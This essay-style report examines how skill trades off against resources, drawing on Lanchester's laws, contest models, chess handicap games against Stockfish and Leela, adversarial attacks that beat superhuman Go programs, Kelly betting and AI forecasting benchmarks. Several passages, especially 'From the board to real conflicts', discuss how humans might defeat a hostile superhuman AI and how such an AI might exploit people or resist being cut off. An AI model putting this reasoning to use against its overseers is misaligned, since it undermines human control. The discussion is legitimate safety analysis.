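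A small, highly effective force may get this benefit without manoeuvring. Suppose 100 greens, each 50 times as effective as a red, face 1,000 reds. Under the square law, the reds have twice the fighting strength and should win. But MacKay argues that the greens would find targets everywhere, while the reds couldn't all attack so few opponents at once. In his equations for this case, only about 82 reds remain when the greens have lost half their units. From that point, the greens win even under the square law. The linear law may therefore be the better guide when a few very capable units face a crowd, at least early in the battle.

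Lanchester's equations include no randomness. Hirshleifer treats them as the extreme case of the ratio form, in which m grows without limit and the side with the larger force, adjusted for effectiveness, always wins. Hwang thinks this reading can mislead, because the equations approximate a random process, and do so well only when the armies are large and not closely matched. In *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019), the weaker side can win only if the battle first reaches a point where the two sides are about even, and each then has about a 50 percent chance of winning. If a battle has a 20 percent chance of reaching that point, the weaker side wins about 10 percent of the time.

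Lanchester's laws fit real battles poorly, including Iwo Jima, Kursk and the Ardennes. MacKay's impression is that the battles with good records were mostly strings of small engagements, rather than the continuous fighting the model assumes. When researchers estimate the exponent on numbers from the data, the results vary widely between battles. One analysis of many battles, which MacKay cites, implies an exponent of 0.7. A side outnumbered three to one would then need only about 2.2 times the effectiveness to match its opponent, less than under either of Lanchester's laws.

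### Evidence from battles

Hwang tested the ratio and difference forms on 315 battles from seventeenth-century European wars, using a historical list that gives the winner, the loser and the number of soldiers on each side. Hwang randomly counted each battle as either a win for one army or a loss for the other. Hwang then fitted both forms, adjusting for the army and the war, and also fitted a more general formula that becomes the difference form when one parameter is 0 and the ratio form when it is 1.

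The estimate for that parameter was 1.13 (standard error 0.22), which is close to the ratio form and far from the difference form. The ratio form was only slightly better at predicting winners, with 67.6 percent correct against 65.4 percent for the difference form. Hwang calls the conclusion tentative.

The estimated decisiveness was 0.70, so an army with twice as many soldiers would win about 62 percent of the time. Hwang's estimate for 188 observations from the Second World War was 3.42, so a side with a two-to-one advantage would win about 91 percent of the time. An advantage worth 400 Elo points would offset a 27-fold deficit if decisiveness were 0.70, but only a twofold deficit if it were 3.42. The two estimates may not be comparable, because the Second World War data give only the ratio of the two sides' "combat power", not headcounts. Hwang also couldn't test the difference form on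 these data, because it requires separate figures for each side.

*Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) discusses other weaknesses of battle records. A headcount omits morale, supplies and intelligence, and commanders send or withhold troops according to how a battle is going. They also choose when to fight. If outnumbered commanders mostly accept battle when they have better troops or better ground, numbers will look less decisive than they are.

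Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, tried to measure the missing factors using battles from 1600 to 1973 for which military historians had scored each side's qualities. According to Jia and Skaperdas's summary, better leadership raised the attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points, better morale by 27, better intelligence by 26 and surprise by 14. Increasing a numerical advantage from 2:1 to 3:1 added about 5 points. Better technology had no clear effect, perhaps because armies that met in battle usually had similar weapons.

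On these figures, a good general helps an army far more than a moderate number of extra soldiers. But the historians who scored the generals knew who had won, which could have led them to score the winners higher. Jia and Skaperdas cite evidence that this bias is not severe, since most of the scores correlate only weakly with the results. Even so, a 45-point effect based on scores given after the fact is much less reliable than an Elo rating, which predicts future games.

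### Small margins and large prizes

The return to skill also depends on the size of the prize and how the contestants divide it. Hirshleifer's p can be a chance of winning or a share of the prize. Suppose p is a share and one side has 1 percent more resources than the other, after adjusting for effectiveness. The stronger side gets 50.2 percent of the prize if m is 1 and 73 percent if m is 100. As m grows without limit, the contest becomes what economists call an all-pay auction, in which the stronger side gets everything and the other side loses what it spent.

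Markets can have the same effect without an organised contest. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen gave two reasons why small differences in talent can bring large differences in income. The first is that customers don't accept quantity in place of quality. Several mediocre concerts don't add up to a great one, and Rosen thought most patients would pay well over 10 percent more for a surgeon who saved 10 percent more lives. The second is that technology lets one performer serve a huge audience at little extra cost. A slightly better singer who could only perform in one hall would earn slightly more than the others, but a slightly better singer who makes recordings can take most of the market.

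Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier applied similar reasoning to executives in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). In their model, a better chief executive raises a company's value by some percentage, so talent is worth most at the largest companies, which outbid the others for it. They estimated that replacing the 250th best chief executive with the best would raise the company's value by only 0.016 percent, or $16 million at a company worth $100 billion. Yet in the model, the best earns about six times as much as the 250th. The model also explains the sixfold rise in American chief executives' pay between 1980 and 2003 without assuming any change in talent, because the value of large companies also rose sixfold.

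Gabaix and Landier inferred the differences in talent from pay and company size, assuming that companies compete for executives. If executives instead get high pay by influencing their own boards, as critics of executive pay argue, the figures are weak evidence about talent. The general point about stakes doesn't depend on the estimate, because a 0.016 percent improvement on a very large sum is worth a lot whatever causes it.

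A large reward therefore does not imply a large margin of skill, because the reward also depends on access to the resources that the skill multiplies. An executive who could add $16 million to a $100 billion company can do so only if its directors appoint them, and the directors can later dismiss them. The job gives the executive influence over far more money than the salary, but not control of it.

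### Alliances, secrecy, new rules and growth

The simplest formulas cover two sides that fight once, in the open, under fixed rules. Versions for several sides generally assume that the odds between any two of them don't depend on the others, which excludes alliances. Suppose three rivals have 40, 30 and 30 units of resources and m is 3. If each fights alone, the strongest has a 54 percent chance of winning. If the other two combine their resources against it, its chance falls to 23 percent.

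Being the strongest can even provoke such an alliance. Hwang modelled bargaining among landlords, capitalists, peasants and workers, and found that when economic conflict is severe, the other classes may exclude the most powerful one. Hwang's example is late nineteenth-century Germany, where the working class was unusually strong and well organised but stayed outside the main political coalition.

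Secrecy also helps the weaker side by making its attacks unpredictable. In *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, the economist Christian Ewerhart (2021) worked out what two sides would do in the difference form if each could choose its forces at random. Depending on how much each side values winning, the result is peace, submission, insurgency or war. In an insurgency, the stronger side keeps a constant force in place, while the weaker side sometimes commits nothing and sometimes attacks with a larger force. If the stronger side knew when an attack was coming, it could prepare for it. A formula that uses each side's average commitment would leave out the effect of this unpredictability.

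Participants may also be able to change the contest itself, as the greens did by splitting the reds, and sometimes a third party changes it. Jia and colleagues report Nti's (2004) result that an organiser who wants both contestants to try as hard as possible should favour the one with less to gain from winning. Casinos bar skilled card counters, which works however good the counters are. A skill brings power only if the people who set the rules are unable or unwilling to bar those who have it.

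Each side also chooses how much to commit. Hwang describes a later model of Hirshleifer's in which each side divides its resources between producing goods and fighting over them. The poorer side has more reason to fight, so conflict can make the two sides more equal. Comparing what two sides own can therefore overstate the richer side's advantage.

Resources also grow between contests. Suppose one side has the same skill as its rival but a tenth of the resources. If m is 3, the odds against it today are 1,000 to 1. But if its resources double every year while its rival's double every two years, it will catch up in less than seven years. Skill at acquiring resources can then matter more than skill at fighting, and the richer side has a reason to force the contest early.

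## How much material superhuman chess skill can replace

A strong chess player who wants an even game against a weaker one can remove some of their own pieces before the start. This is called "giving odds", which is unrelated to the odds of winning. Such games show how much skill can make up for missing resources. Nobody can refight a battle with the same generals and half the soldiers, but chess players can repeat a handicap game as often as they like under the same rules.

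### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played Stockfish 14 with various pieces removed from Stockfish's side. titotal estimates that their own FIDE rating would be about 1,100, compared with 3,549 for Stockfish. With all the pieces on the board, the Elo formula gives titotal about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | What happened | titotal's win rate | Rating that would do as well with equal pieces |
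|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1 loss in 10 games | about 90% | about 3,900 |
| Two bishops | 2 wins in 4 games | about 50% | about 3,550 |
| Rook | 1 win in roughly 50 games | about 2% | about 2,750 |
| Knight | lost every game | none | not estimated |

With an extra queen, titotal planned to avoid terrible mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. On the usual scale, where a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, titotal began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, or 30 percent more. Once all the knights and bishops were gone, the score was 27 to 18, or 50 percent more, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

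An extra rook helped much less than two extra bishops, although it is worth only one point less on that scale. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game. By the time titotal could use it, Stockfish had normally made up most of its material deficit.

The blogger titotal concluded from these games that humans might defeat a superhuman AI if they had a large enough advantage in resources. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared such a conflict to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details hardly matter because the amateur can't expect to win. In reply, titotal wrote that an amateur can beat even Stockfish: "All I need is an extra queen." People might have a large enough advantage if they discovered a hostile AI system early. A less capable AI system that people could control might also beat a more capable one if it had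 enough resources. But titotal added that the experiment gives very little indication of how large the advantage would have to be.

### What a knight is worth

An extra piece is worth more to a better player. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is around the level of an international master (roughly 2,400). It is worth about 600 points to a player rated 1,800, about 300 to one rated 1,100, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Children lose pieces by accident so often that starting with an extra one barely helps them.

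Computer tests showed the opposite pattern. In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, Hintze had Stockfish 11 play itself at 20 search depths with 21 different sets of missing pieces. Losing a piece lowered the ratings of the shallow versions more than those of the deep ones. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Kaufman was estimating how large a rating gap between two people a knight cancels. Hintze measured how far a version's rating fell in a tournament among versions of similar strength, where the deep ones drew many games. He also had to fit several curves to convert the results into ordinary ratings. Even his weakest version with a full set of pieces was rated about 1,600, far above a child.

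The number of rating points a missing knight is worth varies, so a formula that multiplies resources by a constant skill factor would be wrong even in chess, where both sides play by the same rules with the same kinds of pieces.

### A program trained to play from behind

The main objection to titotal's experiment is that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. Stockfish chooses its moves on the assumption that the other side will find the best reply, and its developers tune it for games with equal forces. When it is a queen down, it evaluates every line as lost, so it has little basis for choosing the one in which a player rated 1,100 is most likely to go wrong. A human expert would set traps, and titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better than the engine for this reason.

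Joshi (2025) writes in *Search-contempt* that before 2023 even the top engines couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2,000 when giving a large handicap. Since then, volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, to play at such handicaps. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine assume a weaker opponent. Kaufman, who runs the resulting bots on his home computers, reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that networks later trained for particular handicaps were much stronger.

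Kolby McGowan, another volunteer, describes the training in the same discussion. A Leela network plays at least 400,000 games against a network that imitates human players, and starts each game a piece down. The two never swap colours, so the network trained on these games learns handicap play for one colour and human play for the other.

The search method also matters. An engine like Leela explores continuations one at a time and returns most often to the moves that have worked best so far. It does this for the opponent's moves too, so the longer it searches, the closer the simulated opponent comes to perfect play. Joshi's method, which the bots have used since February 2025, keeps the simulated opponent fallible while Leela continues to improve its own moves. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the engine freezes the proportions in which it has tried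 each reply, and from then on it picks replies at random in those proportions.

Suppose a quiet move gives Leela a 30 percent chance of winning, while a trap gives it 80 percent if the opponent falls for it and 10 percent if not. If a brief search puts the chance of the opponent falling for it at 60 percent, the trap is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10, or 52 percent. An ordinary search would eventually find the right reply and give it nearly all the weight, which would lower the trap's value to about 10 percent. With the proportions frozen at 60 and 40, the trap's value stays at 52 percent, so the engine plays it.

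Joshi tested both methods without a queen against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with the new search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond some point, more computing made the ordinary engine worse at winning from behind, because the extra computing went into solving the wrong problem. The new search improved performance against people online by about 150 rating points.

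It also has to avoid underestimating the opponent too much. McGowan says later versions spend part of each search on ordinary analysis, which prevents most of the blunders caused by assuming weak replies.

### Results against masters and grandmasters

The new bots can give handicaps to players far stronger than titotal. In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means a player has three minutes for the whole game and gains two seconds with each move.

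| Missing from Leela's side | Opponent | Time limit | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 min + 10 s | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players | 3 min + 2 s | won 14 to 2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
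| Rook | Players rated 1,900 to 2,463 | 90 min + 30 s | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 min + 1 s | lost 20 to 14 |

The Lenderman match, reported in Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), was an early success for the specialised networks. Nakamura played Leela in 2025 and, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), had expected the larger handicap to matter more than it did. He had the first move in eight of the fourteen games that Leela played without a rook. He also drew a match of bullet chess, which is faster still, against Leela without a queen.

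The games at 90 minutes, played in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, are the most careful test so far. The players competed for prize money and met at a club, which ruled out secret help from an engine. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* puts Leela's performance in the 31 games it started without one rook at 2,321, meaning that a player with that rating and all their pieces would be expected to score the same. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. The estimate may be too low, because most of the players were aged 12 to 23 and young players are often better than their ratings.

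In all five human wins, the player's accuracy was at least 97 percent on Lichess's measure, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's. Some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious error by its opponent made the game close, and then usually won through smaller errors.

After the event, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that a person would need a rating of about 2,400 to break even at classical time limits against Leela without a rook, and about 2,600 against Leela without a knight. It estimated that breaking even at blitz against Leela without a queen takes nearly the strength of an international master. That is more than 1,000 points above the rating of titotal, who won nine games in ten against Stockfish without a queen. The comparison is imperfect because titotal doesn't mention a time limit, but hardly anyone would have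 predicted so large a difference from Stockfish's results.

The games also changed Kaufman's view of what the pieces are worth at the start of a game. He now values a knight at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8, counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1. On this scale two bishops are worth far more than a rook, which fits titotal's results better than the usual values do.

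In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game match against a bot that gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, which gave each player three minutes and no added time. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games under the new limit, and only Xiong won the prize, after finishing the first day behind. The bot had no network trained for this handicap, so it used one trained to play without a rook.

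### Time pressure and complicated positions

Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, doubted that such results prove anything, because people make silly mistakes in blitz. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Kaufman (2026) agreed that the bots would perform several hundred points worse at long time limits. But he replied that players lose some games through simple blunders and others by gradually being outplayed, and that they often blunder because a difficult position has used up their time.

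The size of the effect is uncertain. Without a rook, Leela performed at 2,909 in blitz against the top grandmasters and at 2,321 in Jerusalem, a difference of about 600 points. But the opponents differed too, and Leela tends to do better against stronger ones. It plays as if its opponents were good enough to score 50 percent, so it often accepts an early draw by repetition, which weaker players are happy to take. Against only the titled players in Jerusalem, it performed at 2,417, which would cut the difference to about 500.

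Grandmaster Awonder Liang scored one win, seven draws and six losses against Leela playing without a knight, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). All six losses came in the ten games played at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman suggested that 10 minutes plus 5 seconds per move would make the knight handicap about even for Nakamura. His 14 to 2 defeat corresponds to a gap of 338 Elo points, so the extra time would have to add about 338 points to his performance.

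Leela also avoids exchanges, whereas titotal planned to seek them. Kaufman points out that avoiding them is sound against any opponent, since being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. A crowded board also gives a human more to calculate before the clock runs out.

Playing for human mistakes can itself be exploited, however. Lichess compares it to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always throws paper to beat someone who favors rock can lose to scissors. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess rating of 2,082, played Leela when it was missing a rook. He blocked the position with pawns and shuffled his king back and forth until the game was drawn. He drew five of his 14 games and won none. Nakamura also drew five of his 14.

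### Equal ratings, unequal use of an extra knight

Two engines with the same rating can differ greatly in how well they use extra material. *Stockfish Handicap Matches* (Kaufman, 2020) describes a test with an old engine, Arasan 14, and a deliberately weakened Stockfish 11, which were almost even in normal chess, with a score of 136 to 135. Kaufman then had each play a much stronger engine, Komodo 14, which started without a knight. Arasan lost by 146 Elo points, while the weakened Stockfish won by 40, a difference of 186 points.

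Kaufman's explanation is partly that he had set Stockfish to seek exchanges and that it judged positions better. The way its developers had weakened it also mattered, because it made many small errors but no huge ones, and a player with an extra knight can make small errors without losing.

The starting position can matter as much as the engine. In the same discussion, the programmer Ed Schröder ran matches in which Stockfish 11 played at full strength but without one knight against a newer version of Arasan. Arasan scored 56.5 percent from one set of opening positions and 86.5 percent from a more realistic set, with the same handicap and time limit. Counting the missing pieces therefore doesn't fully describe a resource advantage, even in a game with only six kinds of piece.

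### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

In Go, researchers have beaten superhuman programs without a handicap. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program by playing it only against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine. The program used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and it learned only from its own side of the games. With less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

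The attacker loses to most amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, a threat KataGo doesn't detect in time. The attacker still won 72 percent of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Human experts have since learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. A 97 percent score against KataGo would put the attacker about 600 points above it, and KataGo is far above the best professionals. Yet most amateurs beat the attacker. KataGo's rating correctly predicts its results against opponents who play ordinary good Go, but KataGo had not played an opponent like the attacker before.

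Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- KataGo's developer added examples of the trap to its training. The repaired program stopped losing to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A different attack, which tricks KataGo into giving away two stones, won 91 percent against an earlier version that searched far less.
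- The team alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. A new one, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81 percent of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move.
- The team built a professional-level program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. It fell for the same trap.

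The repairs helped somewhat, since attacks became harder when the defender searched more. But a person can teach a novice to avoid the trap, while programs far stronger than any human kept losing to small variations of it. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only against opponents that choose moves the way it does.

### From the board to real conflicts

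The chess results support titotal's point that a large enough resource advantage can beat much greater skill. A strong international master with plenty of time should hold their own against Leela when it plays without a rook, and Xiong beat a bot that had given up its queen for a knight. The results also support the idea that a weaker AI system could beat a stronger one if it had more resources, since Arasan usually beat Stockfish when it had an extra knight.

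But any estimate of how much material is enough applies only to the system tested. Play against Stockfish suggested that an extra queen was more than enough for a casual player to win. Better training and search, under the same rules, raised the skill needed to win with that advantage to near master level at blitz. Similarly, a resource advantage that defeats today's AI system might not defeat one designed to exploit the people who hold that advantage.

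The benefit of preparation may also carry over to real conflicts. Leela practised on hundreds of thousands of games against imitations of humans, and the Go attackers practised against a copy of the system they attacked. An AI system might find human institutions harder to imitate than human chess players, because it would have fewer examples to learn from. People who had a copy of the AI system could look for its weaknesses as Wang and colleagues did, though this would be harder if the system kept learning.

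Time pressure could favour either side in a real conflict. A chess engine has to wait for its opponent to move, and the Jerusalem players could think for an hour while Leela answered in seconds. A fast AI system in a conflict wouldn't have to wait, but people who could cut off its access to computers would have less need to match its speed.

Chess also leaves out much that would matter in a conflict with AI. A player can't hide pieces, invent new ones or persuade the opponent's pieces to change sides, and titotal accepts that secrecy, new technology and defections would help the more intelligent side. But the AI's material disadvantage could be far larger than a queen if it faced the world's armed forces while still relying on people for its electricity and servers.

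Chess players can also lose many times while they learn. Against Stockfish playing without a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to get one win, and the pieces were reset for every game.

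## From forecasting accuracy to money

Unlike chess players, forecasters can bet their winnings from one round on the next. An exact formula shows how fast they can turn skill into money this way, but it holds only under narrow conditions. Many forecasters with good accuracy scores would earn nothing from their accuracy.

### The Brier score and the log score

A forecaster who says "70 percent" is neither right nor wrong, so a score has to take the stated probability into account. The Brier score, which Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, use to compare AI models, is the squared error of the forecast:

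Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It is never above zero, and higher scores are better.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
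|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | −0.01 |
| 70% | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 5% | 0.90 | −3.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.9 |

Under both scores, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 percent can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by reporting 70 percent, and a worse score of 0.25 by reporting 90 percent.

The Brier and log scores treat near-certainty differently. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 5 percent chance and another gave it 0.1 percent, their Brier scores are almost the same, but the second forecaster's log score is more than twice as bad. A forecaster who gave the event no chance gets a log score of minus infinity. That penalty suits betting, though it may seem too harsh for a contest. A bettor who is certain of an outcome has no reason to hold any money back, so a single surprise can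 ruin them.

### Kelly's growth rate

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how fast a bettor's wealth can grow. Suppose a contract costs q dollars and pays one dollar if some event happens, and the bettor knows that the true chance, p, is higher than q. If the bettor stakes a fraction f of their wealth, a win multiplies the wealth by 1 − f + f/q and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Successive results multiply, so their logarithms add, and over many bets the average logarithm determines how rich the bettor becomes:

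growth per bet = p × ln(1 − f + f/q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

Staking too little wastes the advantage, and staking too much makes the losses too deep to recover from. Growth is highest at the stake that gamblers call the Kelly bet. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, use a quarter of it in an automated trader:

f = (p − q) / (1 − q)

With this stake, a win multiplies wealth by p/q and a loss multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − q). Putting these into the growth formula gives:

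best growth per bet = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The amount by which a bettor can increase the logarithm of their wealth per bet, on average, is their expected log score minus that of someone who repeats the market price. For example, a bettor whose expected log score is 0.01 better than the market price's can gain an average of 0.01 in log wealth per bet.

The forecaster's edge is the difference between their more accurate probability and the contract's price. The table shows how much a forecaster earns with different edges when the contract costs 50 cents.

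| True chance | Kelly bet | Growth in log wealth per bet | Typical result of 1,000 bets | Brier score (the price scores 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% of wealth | 0.0002 | 1.2-fold | 0.2499 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.005 | 150-fold | 0.2475 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.020 | 560-million-fold | 0.24 |

Growth is roughly proportional to the square of the edge. Doubling the edge from 5 to 10 percentage points quadruples the growth rate, because the bettor can stake twice as much and each dollar staked earns twice as much. A profitable advantage can look small on an accuracy leaderboard, as the last column shows. A Brier score 1 percent lower than the market's is enough for a 150-fold gain over 1,000 bets.

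These are typical results, and individual outcomes vary widely because of luck. About 6 in 100 bettors with the 5-point edge would have lost money after 1,000 bets.

Kelly's result also covers bettors who are wrong about the odds. If they size their bets by their own beliefs, their wealth grows at the rate by which their log score beats the price's, and shrinks if the price's score is better. If the true chance is 55 percent but a bettor believes it is 60 percent, the bettor picks the favorable side of a 50-cent contract but stakes twice the optimal amount, which leaves almost no growth. Betting a quarter of the amount Kelly's formula recommends protects against such errors, and with accurate beliefs it still achieves about 44 percent of the best possible growth.

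### Where the compounding stops

Trading costs directly reduce a forecaster's edge. Sellers ask more for a contract than buyers offer, and *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gap is often 2 to 5 cents on prediction markets. If a contract with a 55 percent chance of paying out $1 costs 52 cents instead of 50, the highest rate at which a bettor can grow their money falls by almost two-thirds. At that rate, 1,000 bets multiply the money by 6 instead of 150.

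Large bets also move the price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event with a 60 percent chance happens. It costs 50 cents, and the price rises by a cent for every $1,000 spent on it. After $10,000 of buying, the price reaches 60 cents and further buying is no longer profitable. The expected profit is about $940, and a billionaire could expect to make no more from this contract than someone with $10,000. Once bettors have more money than they can profitably bet, their profits stop compounding and depend on how many mispriced contracts they can find and how much money other people have put into them.

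The best-known example of a limit on how large a successful fund can grow is the Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies. Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), puts the fund's average return at about 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. At that rate, $20 million would have grown to more than $100 trillion over the period. But the firm holds the fund to around $10 billion and pays out the profits, because larger trades would move prices too far against it.

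Kelly's formula also assumes that the bettor makes one bet at a time. If ten contracts depend on the same election, a bettor who stakes 10 percent of their wealth on each has staked everything on one event. If the chance of winning is 55 percent, the bettor has a 45 percent chance of losing everything.

Rivals with the same information do more lasting damage. Suppose a forecaster's model correctly gives a contract a 60 percent chance, but a rival with the same model has already bid the price up from 50 cents to 58. The forecaster is as accurate as before, but the edge has shrunk to a fifth of its size, from 10 points to 2, and the forecaster's money can grow only about a twenty-fourth as fast.

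### Accurate forecasts that nobody can use

Someone who copies the market price gets the market's score, which is usually very good. But their log-score advantage over the price is exactly zero, and so is the growth rate of their money. A less accurate forecaster can still make money by betting only when they know the market is wrong.

Outside betting, the value of a forecast depends on the decision it informs. Meteorologists often use the cost-loss model, in which someone can pay a cost C for protection against bad weather or risk a loss L. Protection is worth buying when the probability of bad weather is higher than C/L. Changing the forecast from 30 to 60 percent is therefore useless to anyone who would have bought protection at 30 percent.

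Suppose it rains on half of days, and rain costs an unprotected market stall $100. Forecaster A gives a 20 percent chance of rain on half of the days and an 80 percent chance on the other half. Forecaster B gives a 0 percent chance on a fifth of the days and a 62.5 percent chance on the rest. Both are well calibrated, meaning it rains as often as they say it will.

| Forecast | Brier score | Average daily cost if protection costs $10 | Average daily cost if protection costs $50 |
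|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0.25 | $10 | $50 |
| Forecaster A | 0.16 | $10 | $35 |
| Forecaster B | 0.1875 | $8 | $40 |

Forecaster A has the better Brier score but is worthless to a stallholder whose protection costs $10. The stallholder should buy protection whenever the chance of rain is above 10 percent, and A never forecasts less than 20 percent. With forecaster B, the same stallholder can skip protection on one day in five. The Brier score amounts to an average over users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, so it can hide large differences in how useful forecasters are to a particular user.

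In the early 1950s the mathematician David Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as good as another for every user if, and only if, someone could reproduce the second source's reports by adding random noise to the first's. For example, if a newspaper prints A's forecasts but mistakenly swaps 20 and 80 percent on one day in ten, nobody should prefer the newspaper to A. Neither A nor B passes Blackwell's test against the other, so which of them is more skilled depends on the user.

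### AI systems against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that the accuracy of several systems is statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the measured one would appear about 41 percent of the time. Cassi AI's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms.

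A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024. In that round, the superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although teams do better than individuals. The AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable over time.

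Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey, taken before the result, in which some superforecasters expressed similar doubts. One noted that new AI systems enter every two weeks, so one of them would eventually beat the human score by chance. The median superforecaster surveyed still expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by giving people and AI systems the same new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

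Metaculus's points are hundredths of a unit of log score, so Kelly's result can be used to convert a lead in points into a growth rate for a bettor's wealth. If the bots had set the prices and the professionals had bet against them, the professionals' wealth would have grown by about 22 percent per question in that quarter of 2025 and about 0.25 percent per question in summer 2026.

Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's contests as evidence that professionals were still well ahead of the bots. The two 2026 seasons don't support that, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer. Combining more bots didn't help, and a team of all 274 finished 12.08 points behind the professionals.

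In another Metaculus contest, the Summer Cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. (De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters such contests.)

These contests mostly ask whether something will happen, but decision-makers often need to know what will happen if they choose one policy over another. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. He adds that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that the experts he consulted thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI. In the summer they gave a 5 percent chance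 that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems in 2026.

### AI systems against the market price

Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The system only matched the market, and its written explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100 percent while the market stayed in the low 90s. They were right, but anyone who used Kelly's formula to bet on their forecast would have staked their entire wealth.

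ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for each question it takes from a prediction platform. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used 423,396 of their forecasts to test whether entrants beat that price. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

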